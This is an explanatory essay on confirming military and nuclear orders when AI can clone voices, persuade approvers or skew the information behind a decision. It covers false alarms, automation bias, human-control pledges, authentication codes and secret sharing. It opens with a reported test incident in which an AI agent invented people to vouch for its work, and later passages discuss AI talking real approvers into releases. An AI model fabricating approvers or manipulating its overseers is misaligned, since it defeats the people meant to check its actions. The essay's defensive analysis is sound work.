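An AI system can also invent approvers instead of copying real ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded in its *Incident Report* 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent made up people to vouch for its work, and a human reviewer refused to approve the work. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

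A k-of-n rule offers some protection against invented people because it lists the approvers in advance. The depot officer would not find the stranger's name on the list. But the list does not protect against an impostor who imitates someone on it.

### A false voice on a hotline

Rival governments keep hotlines to clear up misunderstandings before they lead to war. In *Securing the Signal*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Steins (2025) lists AI impersonation as one of four ways such hotlines could fail. Steins worries that a convincing fake could trigger a military response in a crisis, when leaders may value speed over caution.

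Recognition is especially weak evidence here. A leader may have spoken to a foreign counterpart only a few times, often through an interpreter whose voice the leader may not know. The risk also depends on the type of line, because a cloned voice is of little use on one that carries only text.

Steins cites fake video calls to European officials and a fake video of Kyiv's mayor. These incidents show that officials can be fooled, but not that anyone has broken into a protected hotline. Steins proposes biometric checks, including voiceprint recognition, but rates voiceprint recognition as the option with the highest risk of misuse.

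Even an authentic message can be doubted or misread. Steins describes a communication line that American and Russian forces used in Syria to avoid clashes. Russia began to send ambiguous threats over it, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. Before one attack, Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, and they replied that they were staying. The Russians misread this authentic reply, attacked, and suffered dozens of casualties.

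### When people doubt the real leader

Leaders have helped to stop coups by speaking to soldiers who knew their voices. Good voice fakes make this harder, because soldiers who hear the real leader may suspect a forgery.

Gabon had an early case of such suspicion. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and was treated abroad, while his government gave vague and sometimes conflicting accounts of his health. On 31 December he appeared in a New Year video, moving stiffly and looking unlike himself. Mother Jones (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, argued that the video was a deepfake, a forgery made with AI. A week after the broadcast, soldiers took over state radio in a failed coup attempt.

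MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports that forensic analysis did not show that the video of Bongo was a deepfake, and attributes his appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

Suspicion of a forgery may not have motivated the soldiers. *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (DW, 2019) reports that they said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. That sounds like a complaint that the president was sick, rather than missing. It is clearer that the recording did not convince people that Bongo was in charge. President Erdoğan's live conversation with a journalist during the Turkish coup attempt was better evidence that he was in charge.

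If a depot officer mistakes the real general for a clone, a garrison under attack may not get its ammunition, which would be a failure on the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. The possibility of a fake also gives an excuse to an officer who does not want to obey. It is hard to disprove an officer's claim that he thought the general was a clone, whether he was trying to delay an unlawful order or helping a coup by ignoring a lawful one.

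### Persuading the real approver

Instead of impersonating a general, an AI system might try to persuade the real one to approve, in which case every identity check would succeed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the stronger evidence here because people acted rather than only reporting a change of opinion.

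Approving a weapons release is very different from giving to charity. A donor is free to say yes, but an officer has to follow rules and may have to justify the decision to a superior or a court. The study therefore cannot show how often an AI system would talk an officer into a bad release. It does suggest that training approvers to resist human persuaders may not prepare them for the most persuasive arguments they could face.

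A second approver helps if that person is harder to convince or hears the opposing argument. If one AI system gives both approvers the same argument, it can mislead them both, just as one false register entry can mislead two depot officers.

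## What is a real person's approval worth if AI supplies the facts?

An AI system can influence a weapons release by supplying the information a general relies on, without imitating him or arguing with him. Suppose software at regional headquarters combines drone pictures, radio intercepts and patrol reports into a single display, which shows lorries two hours from the border as enemy tanks. The general orders the anti-tank rockets out. When the depot officer rings back, the general confirms the quantity and the recipient, and a second officer agrees.

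Every check has worked, but the depot is still about to release rockets in response to an attack that isn't happening. Authentication protects the order after the general gives it, but the information he based it on was already wrong. If the officer rang the general on a third line, he would sincerely give the same answer. The officer would learn more by asking somebody near the border what they could see.

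The display could also mislead the general without containing anything false. For example, if four analysts had studied the pictures and only one thought the vehicles were tanks, the display could quote that analyst alone.

### Two attacks that never happened

False pictures of this kind predate modern AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America), the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile strike because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

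The command posts were all displaying the same false data, so they appeared to confirm one another. The officers learned that the data was false by checking the sensors, which the error had not affected.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to resolve because the error began in the sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre outside Moscow when his system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the system gave the warning its highest confidence level. Investigators later concluded that satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of missile launches.

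Ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles at that distance, so Petrov had no second instrument to consult in time. But he had some knowledge that did not come from the satellites. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the warning system was new. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain.

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, may give Petrov slightly too much credit when she writes that his judgement alone averted a possible catastrophe. His superiors could also have waited for the radars, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has doubted that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. But if Petrov had reported the attack as real, they would have had only minutes to decide whether to wait.

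### What a second source adds

A rough calculation shows why it matters where the second report comes from. (All the figures are illustrative.) Suppose that on a tense day the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. The satellites detect 99% of real attacks, and on a day without an attack they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If they report an attack, the probability that it is real is:

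(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50, or 50%

Real attacks are so rare that even when an excellent sensor reports one, the probability that it is real is only about 50%. Suppose that the radars are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The probability then rises to 99.9% if they also report missiles, and falls to about 1% if they detect nothing when missiles should be in view.

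The second report is much weaker evidence of an attack if the same software processes the data from both sensors. Suppose that whenever the software produces a false satellite warning, it has a 50% chance of also producing a matching false radar track. When the president sees both, the probability of a real attack is now only 66%.

Software that combines data from several sensors can still be useful, but somebody needs to be able to check the sensor data directly, as the officers did in 1979.

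### How could AI spoil the picture?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology about such risks. Several feared "good decisions based on bad information", according to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). An adversary might try to deceive a president into retaliating against an attack that had not happened. It might also try to make the president doubt reports of a real attack, or the readiness and loyalty of American forces. Both doubts threaten the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

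The interviewees also described how AI could mislead a president without anyone intending it. One said that a language model can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing. A president might assume that experienced staff had spent hours on it, when nobody had weighed the evidence in it. A leader who has minutes to choose between prepared options, and who may never have rehearsed the decision, is unlikely to notice.

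This is why Shaw and colleagues regard keeping a "human in the loop", so that a machine cannot act without a person's decision, as only the first necessary step. The organisation's own advisers prompted the study by suggesting that this step might not be enough, so that idea is not a finding from the interviews. The interviewees included the organisation's vice-chair, and the report is not a consensus. It is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but it cannot show how likely any of these deceptions is.

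In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*), Dumbacher (2025) describes two ways a false warning of an attack could reach a president. In one, an AI system that interprets early-warning data "hallucinates" an attack, and its operators cannot see how it reached that conclusion. In the other, a deepfake spreads through social media and affects how officials interpret real events, so that they might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on an American ally.

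The second route exists because officials trying to verify a warning also look at open sources, including foreign news and social media. Dumbacher adds that President Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. The president can therefore see a forgery on his phone before any analyst has examined it.

Her examples show that forgeries of wartime leaders circulate widely. In 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and in 2023 another led people to believe that President Putin had announced a full mobilisation. Neither is known to have affected a nuclear decision. Satellites detect missile launches by their heat, which a video cannot fake, so a deepfake alone is unlikely to produce a convincing warning of a missile attack. A deepfake seems more dangerous in a slower crisis, when a president considering a first strike has to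 judge an enemy's intentions, which satellites cannot detect.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A human in the loop protects against false information only if they sometimes disagree with the machine. Psychologists have measured automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, in several settings.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments were correct.

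Experience helps, but less than one might hope. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
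| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Even so, when the machine gave a wrong answer, very experienced radiologists also answered wrongly more than half the time.

These figures also suggest that giving two approvers the same bad advice makes them roughly ten times as likely to both be wrong. If their remaining mistakes were independent, two very experienced readers who are each wrong 18% of the time would both be wrong in about 3% of cases. If a bad suggestion raised each reader's error rate to 55%, both would be wrong in about 30% of cases. The second reader is still useful, because one reader alone would be wrong in 55%.

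Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a task closer to military work, in which 9,000 adults from nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An official who has used a chatbot for a few months might therefore be more vulnerable to bad AI advice than an official who has never used one.

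None of these people was a warning officer facing an apparent nuclear attack. Such officers train for false alarms, and the stakes would probably make them more careful. But time pressure could make them less careful, and the radiologists' results suggest that professional skill may not be enough. Petrov rejected his computer's warning partly because he knew the system's weaknesses. An officer would find it harder to reject a warning from an AI system that had been right for ten years.

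### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

Many of the specialists Shaw and colleagues interviewed thought AI could reduce the risk of a false alarm. It can search far more sensor data than people can, and might recognise sunlight on clouds, which the Soviet early-warning system mistook for missile launches in 1983. Faster analysis could also give a president several more minutes to think.

The main technical obstacle is a shortage of examples. Nobody has ever launched a large-scale nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system on missile tests and synthetic data (artificial records of imagined attacks). One interviewee urged great care with such data. The report suggests a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on whether a warning was real. This resembles k-of-n approval and has the same weakness, since the models might all misread the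 same unfamiliar event if they were trained on the same imagined attacks.

Shaw and colleagues also discuss cryptographic records that could verify which data engineers used to train a model. Similar records could show that nobody had altered a satellite image. But an authentic image from the Soviet satellites in 1983 would still have shown sunlight that looked like missiles.

Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, and confine it to jobs such as cybersecurity and switching on backup power. Other specialists are less categorical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford University specialist in cyber policy, sees benefits in using AI for maintenance and operational planning, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argue in War on the Rocks (2024) that without clear guidance,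 the armed forces might pass up valuable uses of AI or adopt it in ways that undermine nuclear safety and deterrence.

Nuclear forces have reasons to adopt AI slowly. Much of the American system is deliberately old-fashioned, because its operators keep vital parts physically separate from larger networks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the argument that the dangers of AI may make governments more cautious about using it in early warning. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI's role in nuclear-armed states is still at an early stage, but that its adoption is accelerating.

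Shanahan points out that a decision to use nuclear weapons is meant to come at the end of a long process involving many systems. Having many systems reduces the danger from any single faulty report, provided the systems are separate. It also means AI could influence a decision through an intelligence summary or a planning tool that nobody thinks of as part of nuclear command.

The safest way to use AI in attack warning is probably to add it to the existing sensors and staff without replacing either. An AI system that looked only for reasons to doubt a warning could not raise a false alarm, although it might delay the response to a real attack. Governments would also have to resist the temptation to save money by cutting staff.

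### What have governments promised?

In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the promise unusually broad, because it covers the facts that reach the president as well as the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in August 2022.

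President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle in November 2024, the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. A president could personally order a strike because of an AI system's false warning without violating the statement.

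The following month, Congress stated in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section names three areas of concern: how weapons function, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. The second protects authentication, which the other pledges do not mention, but it covers messages from commanders and not false warnings sent to them.

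Section 1638 also allows for AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision. The section's official heading is "Sense of Congress", and it states what AI "should not" do but sets no penalty or test.

The table compares these pledges with later ones, using wording collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

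| Pledge | What it puts under human control | Does it expressly cover the facts behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No, though it protects "nuclear safeguards" in general |
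| China, 2025 | Weapons systems, with humans bearing ultimate responsibility | No |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | No |
| Russia, 2026 | The nuclear field in general, where human judgement plays a "decisive role" | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |

The Trump administration kept the word "informing" in 2026 but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". The change may mean nothing, but it is easier to keep a promise to have a human somewhere in the process than a promise to have one at every critical step.

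The Arms Control Association notes that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" describes a weapon that needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. It does not cover warning reports, so the term could apply both to an officer who examines the raw radar data and to one who reads an AI system's summary and passes it on.

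In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, reports that none of the nuclear-armed states supported it and that they objected to its vague language.

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in a draft defence bill, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Congress had not passed the defence bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National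 Security Outlook* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In a joint declaration the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

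Dumbacher's proposals deal more directly with false information. She wants intelligence agencies to label AI-generated material consistently, as the agency that analyses American satellite imagery already does in its reports. She also suggests that a president considering a first strike should have to wait while intelligence staff validate the information behind it. She argues that the United States can accept the delay because enough of its forces would survive an attack to retaliate. The wait would give staff time to ask the people at the sensors what they could see, as NORAD officers did in 1979, though they might still miss the error, especially if they relied on the same AI system as the president.

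## Which ways of confirming an order resist impersonation?

Waiting while staff check a report may reveal that there is no attack, but the depot officer also has to know whether the general gave the order. A familiar voice is no longer good evidence of that, so the officer needs a check that an imitation cannot pass.

### A question about a book

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, seemingly from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but sent from an unfamiliar number. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. According to Bloomberg, the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the speech and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

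The question worked because the answer was recent and private. But the executive was already suspicious, and had to think of a good question on the spot. An impostor who had read the two men's messages might have known the title, and the real Vigna might have forgotten it. Nobody can calculate how likely an impostor is to answer such a question correctly, so it is better used as an extra precaution than as the rule for releasing rockets.

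Standard questions are worse, because many people may know the answers. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current American digital identity guidelines, tells organisations not to prompt users for facts such as the name of their first pet when they choose a password.

### A code that the caller has to guess

The strength of a random code is easier to calculate. Suppose that headquarters generates a code of six characters, each chosen at random from 32 symbols (the letters and digits, without four that people easily confuse). It keeps one copy and sends another to the depot by courier in a sealed envelope. The number of possible codes is:

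32⁶ = 1,073,741,824, or about 1.07 billion

An impostor who sounds exactly like the general, and knows everything the general has ever said in public, has a 1 in 1.07 billion chance of guessing the code on the first attempt, or about 1 in 358 million if the officer allows three attempts. Imitating the general doesn't help, because the code is unrelated to the general's voice, habits or memories. Knowing about the general would help if the general had chosen the code, since people tend to choose dates and words that mean something to them.

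The limit on attempts matters as much as the code's length. Without a limit, a computer testing 1,000 codes a second would try every possible depot code in about 12 days. NIST normally allows no more than 100 consecutive failures before the organisation must disable that method of logging in. One hundred guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a six-digit code, the shortest NIST accepts, and a 1 in 10.7 million chance of finding the depot's code.

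Longer codes are harder to guess but also harder to use. *Nuclear Command and Control* mentions that American weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable in battlefield conditions. The depot's code has six characters drawn from 32 symbols, which makes it about as strong as nine digits and well within that limit.

These odds apply only while the code is secret. A thief who photographs the card doesn't need to guess, so security depends on how the card is kept as well as how random the code is. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers*, guidance for an earlier edition, says people are expected to keep backup code lists in a locked container and recommends procedures for cancelling lost or stolen lists. It also describes email as unsuitable for delivering them.

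### Seven methods compared

The table compares the main ways to confirm an order. The delays are rough estimates for a depot whose staff have practised the procedure.

| Method | What it proves | General weakness | Delay | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a known number | Somebody at that number confirms the order | The line or the person answering may not be trustworthy | Minutes | Impossible |
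| Challenge and response | The other person has the right card or secret | Theft, or tricking the real holder into answering | Under a minute | Needs a working two-way link |
| Sealed one-time code | The sender had the matching code | Theft or copying before use; the receiver cannot ask questions | Minutes | Works if the order itself arrives |
| Hardware key (a device that signs messages) | The device signed this exact message | Theft, or a screen that shows the signer a different message | Under a minute | A courier can carry the signed message |
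| Meeting in person | A person the officer knows is giving the order | That person may be under threat or misinformed | Hours | Works if people can travel |
| Waiting period | Nothing about identity; it gives others time to object | Useless if nobody who might object knows about the order | Set by the rule | Time passes, but objections cannot arrive |
| k-of-n approval across separate institutions | Enough of the named approvers agreed | The institutions may share staff, systems or false information | Minutes to hours | Blocks release if too few can reply |

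No method is best on every measure. Meeting in person gives the strongest evidence of identity but is the slowest method. A sealed code works without a telephone but shows only that the sender had the code. Combining two methods helps most when an event that defeats one would not defeat the other. For example, a call-back works well with a sealed code because someone who takes over a telephone line does not learn the code kept in a safe.

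A waiting period only delays a forged order unless somebody uses the time to check it. If the depot must tell the ordnance office, which manages the army's ammunition, and then wait an hour before releasing rockets, staff at the office can ask why the unit wants them.

k-of-n approval is harder for an impostor to defeat when the approvers belong to separate institutions. If all three approvers work on the general's staff, they may obey the same faked voice or check the same register. An approver at the ordnance office has a different commander and should have different records. Even with separate institutions, a higher k reduces wrongful releases but blocks more legitimate orders.

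### What NIST accepts and rejects

NIST wrote its guidelines for people logging in to government computer systems, not for releasing weapons, but the problem is similar and NIST gives reasons for many of its decisions.

The secret that the user carries from one channel to the other must be random and at least six digits long. It works only once and expires within 10 minutes. Both channels may end at the same device, as long as the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's involvement.

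NIST no longer accepts confirmation in which the user compares a code on two screens and taps "approve", because users may tap without comparing. Attackers have exploited this by sending repeated requests until somebody approves one to make the requests stop. Having to transfer the code from one screen to the other shows that the user is taking part. By the same reasoning, the depot officer should ask headquarters to state the quantity and recipient, instead of reading them out and waiting for a yes.

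Email is not acceptable for out-of-band authentication, because often only a password protects the account and someone may be able to intercept or redirect the messages.

Codes sent through the public telephone network are the only method NIST classes as "restricted". An organisation may use them if it accepts the risk, warns its users, offers an alternative and plans for NIST no longer allowing them. It should first check for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card or the transfer of a number to another provider. NIST's *Change Log* records that the guidelines no longer ban internet telephone numbers.

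The depot's directory needs similar protection, because calling the general's "known" number would prove little if a single email could change it. NIST treats changing a registered telephone number as adding a new means of logging in, with its own checks.

The guidelines also prohibit software from identifying people by their voices, and they allow fingerprints and faces only together with a physical device. Listeners in the experiments on voice clones accepted many fakes, so a depot has good reason not to accept a familiar voice as proof of identity either.

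NIST does not count any out-of-band method as resistant to phishing, which means tricking people into giving their credentials to an impostor. If a person can read out or type a code, an impostor who obtains it can pass it on. Only cryptographic methods that tie the response to one connection or recipient qualify, because the response is then useless anywhere else. At its highest level of security, NIST also requires a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, to make it harder for malicious software to use a key without its owner's knowledge.

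### Approving one act

If an approval reads only "release authorised", somebody can use it for a different consignment or use it again the next day. It should name the item, quantity, place and recipient, and give an expiry time and a serial number. For example, it might read "40 anti-tank rockets, from the north depot to the garrison at the bridge, before 6 am, order 417". After the release, the depot crosses off order 417 and refuses any later request with that number.

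Each detail in an approval prevents a particular misuse. If the approval doesn't state a quantity, the recipient could ask for 400 rockets. If it doesn't name a place, someone might use it to open several depots at once. If it has no expiry time, a plotter could save it from an exercise and use it in a coup.

The check must also protect these details from alteration. The licence that GAO investigators altered in 2007 was genuine except for the quantity, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. A seller who confirmed only that the regulator had issued a licence to that buyer would have missed the change.

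A plain six-character code has this weakness too, because it stays the same if somebody alters the order it accompanies. Headquarters can avoid this by calculating the code from the order. Suppose that a sealed card contains two secret numbers, 3 and 7, and that the rule is to multiply the quantity by the first and add the second. (The numbers are small so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.) For 40 rockets, the code is:

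3 × 40 + 7 = 127

If somebody changes 40 to 400, the right code becomes 1,207. A person who saw the first message cannot work out the new code, because the secret numbers might equally have been 1 and 87, or 2 and 47. Those pairs also give 127 for 40 rockets, but 487 and 847 for 400.

A real system would turn the whole order, including the place and the expiry time, into a number, and would calculate the code as the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If the prime is about a billion and the secret numbers are random, every possible code for an altered order is equally likely, so a forger has about a 1 in a billion chance of guessing the right one. This corrects the flaw in the textbook's "attack Russia" example, in which a forger could construct a false message from one genuine message. The depot must use each pair of secret numbers only once, because two orders coded with the same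 pair would reveal both numbers.

### How several people can hold one key

Similar arithmetic lets several people hold a key jointly. The cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented this technique, called secret sharing, in 1979.

Suppose that the key to a magazine is the number 7, and that any two of three officers should be able to recover it. Headquarters picks a random step, say 3, and adds it repeatedly:

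| | Key | First officer | Second officer | Third officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The first and second officers can see that their numbers differ by 3, so they count back one step from 10 and find 7. The first and third are two places apart and differ by 6, so they also find a step of 3. An officer who knows only one number doesn't know the step, so the key could be anything. (Real systems again use remainders, so that one share gives no hint at all.)

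On a graph, these numbers lie on a straight line that starts at the key. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require three officers, headquarters uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

*Nuclear Command and Control* extends this to people of different ranks. In its invented example, two British cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can unlock a weapon if the prime minister has been assassinated. Each minister has a point on a line through the key, and each general has a point on a plane that contains the line. Two ministers can find the line, while three generals, or two generals and a minister, can find the plane. Either is enough to find the key.

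Secret sharing enforces a k-of-n rule without a clerk to count signatures, but it cannot stop an impersonator whose voice deceives k officers. Whoever assembles the key also knows it afterwards, so headquarters has to replace it. Threshold signatures, developed later, avoid this because each holder's device contributes part of a signature on one particular order, and no device ever contains the whole key.

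### Randomness and hard mathematics

A sealed one-time code does not become easier to forge as computers improve. If its numbers are random and stay secret, every answer is equally likely, so even a computer of unlimited power can only guess.

With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it. The depot therefore doesn't need to store a secret for each order, and a thief who copies its public key can't use it to forge orders. With sealed codes, however, a dishonest depot officer who opened the card could write a false order and claim that it came from headquarters.

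But anyone with the public key could, in principle, work out the private key. Doing so requires solving a mathematical problem that would take far too long. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer quoted in Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, says that people could find a solution, "but not without taking a very long amount of time". A better method of solving the problem could therefore weaken every signature that depends on it, without anyone stealing a card or opening a safe.

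Some systems rely on both kinds of protection. The public-key cryptography behind American weapon locks depends on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, although the authentication codes do not.

### What AI changed in late 2026

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the signatures that most organisations use today, so NIST has standardised replacements. The signature scheme ML-DSA and ML-KEM, which sets up keys for encryption, both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

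On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased version of its model Claude discovered. The main result is a method for quantum computers that solves some of the problems behind both standards faster than earlier methods when the keys are extremely large. At the key sizes people use, it needs far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

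That was the finding of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers that had seen the results in advance. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged the required resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. On 3 December NIST also reaffirmed its confidence in the standards but said, without giving new dates, that it would retire the older algorithms sooner than planned, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports.

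Confidence in the long-term future of these standards did fall somewhat. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic called its result a limited signal that people might later find weaknesses in structured lattices, the more regular kind that both standards use. Its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system was affected.

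A separate set of discoveries concerns cryptography already in use. AI companies have reported these to the American government but have not published them. On 2 December three US agencies said jointly that recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". One of them, the National Security Agency, also issued a separate notice calling the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security specialist who reconciles the two statements by explaining that an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a better method appears.

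Attackers who record messages now and break the cryptography later threaten secrets more than approvals, because approvals expire. If somebody breaks a signature scheme in 2035, a forged 2026 approval for rockets would be useless, but they could forge a new one for any lock or depot computer that still accepts the scheme. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), plans for all its systems to use quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2031, with some exceptions.

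Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the review group recommended designing systems so that staff can replace a scheme quickly, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. A depot could require two signatures on each order, one from ML-DSA and one from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that does not use lattices. A forger would have to break both schemes. The new attack does not affect SLH-DSA, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The sealed codes in the depot's safe need no change because their security does not depend on lattices.

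### The forged order at the depot

Suppose the depot now requires two approvals, one from regional headquarters and one from the ordnance office, which has its own staff, telephones and code cards. Each approval covers a single order and carries a code calculated from that order's details. The officer treats a telephone call, whoever seems to be speaking, only as notice that an order may be on its way.

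A caller who sounds exactly like the general telephones at 11.40 pm, mentions last week's inspection, and orders 40 rockets for a unit that will arrive at 4 am. He says the enemy is close and there is no time for formalities.

The officer writes down the details and ends the call, without trying to judge the voice. He then rings headquarters on the number in the depot's directory and asks what it has ordered. The duty officer there finds no order in the log and wakes the general, who knows of none. The forgery fails after about ten minutes, and headquarters can warn its other depots.

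If the impostor had an accomplice at the headquarters telephone, the accomplice could confirm the order but would still need a valid code. They would have three attempts to guess one, at odds of hundreds of millions to one against, though an insider with access to the codes could supply it. The ordnance office would remain an obstacle, because its staff would call the general themselves before approving anything. A successful theft now needs an impostor and at least two corrupt or careless offices. But if one computer system produced both offices' approvals, breaking into it could be enough.

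If the real general wants the rockets for an attack on parliament, the procedure helps only if the ordnance office refuses. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, distinguishes the "integrity" of command, which means that forces act only on genuine orders, from its "soundness", which concerns whether those orders are good. Commanders have a strong incentive to fund measures that protect integrity because these protect their control, but they often resist checks on soundness because these limit that control. A general may therefore welcome the code cards and object to the ordnance office's veto.

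### When nobody can confirm

If the officer rings headquarters and the line is dead, that may be evidence of impersonation, because an impostor would want the line dead.

Suppose that the officer would normally be 95% sure that such an order was genuine. The line fails on 1% of ordinary nights, but an impostor manages to cut it half the time. (All these figures are illustrative.) The probability that the order is genuine falls to:

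(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28, or 28%

An invading army would also cut telephone lines. If half of all genuine wartime orders arrived when the line was dead, the dead line would not be evidence for either explanation, and the officer could remain 95% sure.

The right decision also depends on which mistake is worse. If arming a coup would be ten times as harmful as leaving a garrison short of rockets, the officer should release them only if the order is more than about 91% (10 ÷ 11) likely to be genuine. He should therefore refuse on the ordinary night and release on the wartime one. But he cannot know these probabilities when the order arrives, and an impostor will try to convince him that the war has started. His superiors should decide beforehand which rule applies and how they will announce a change.

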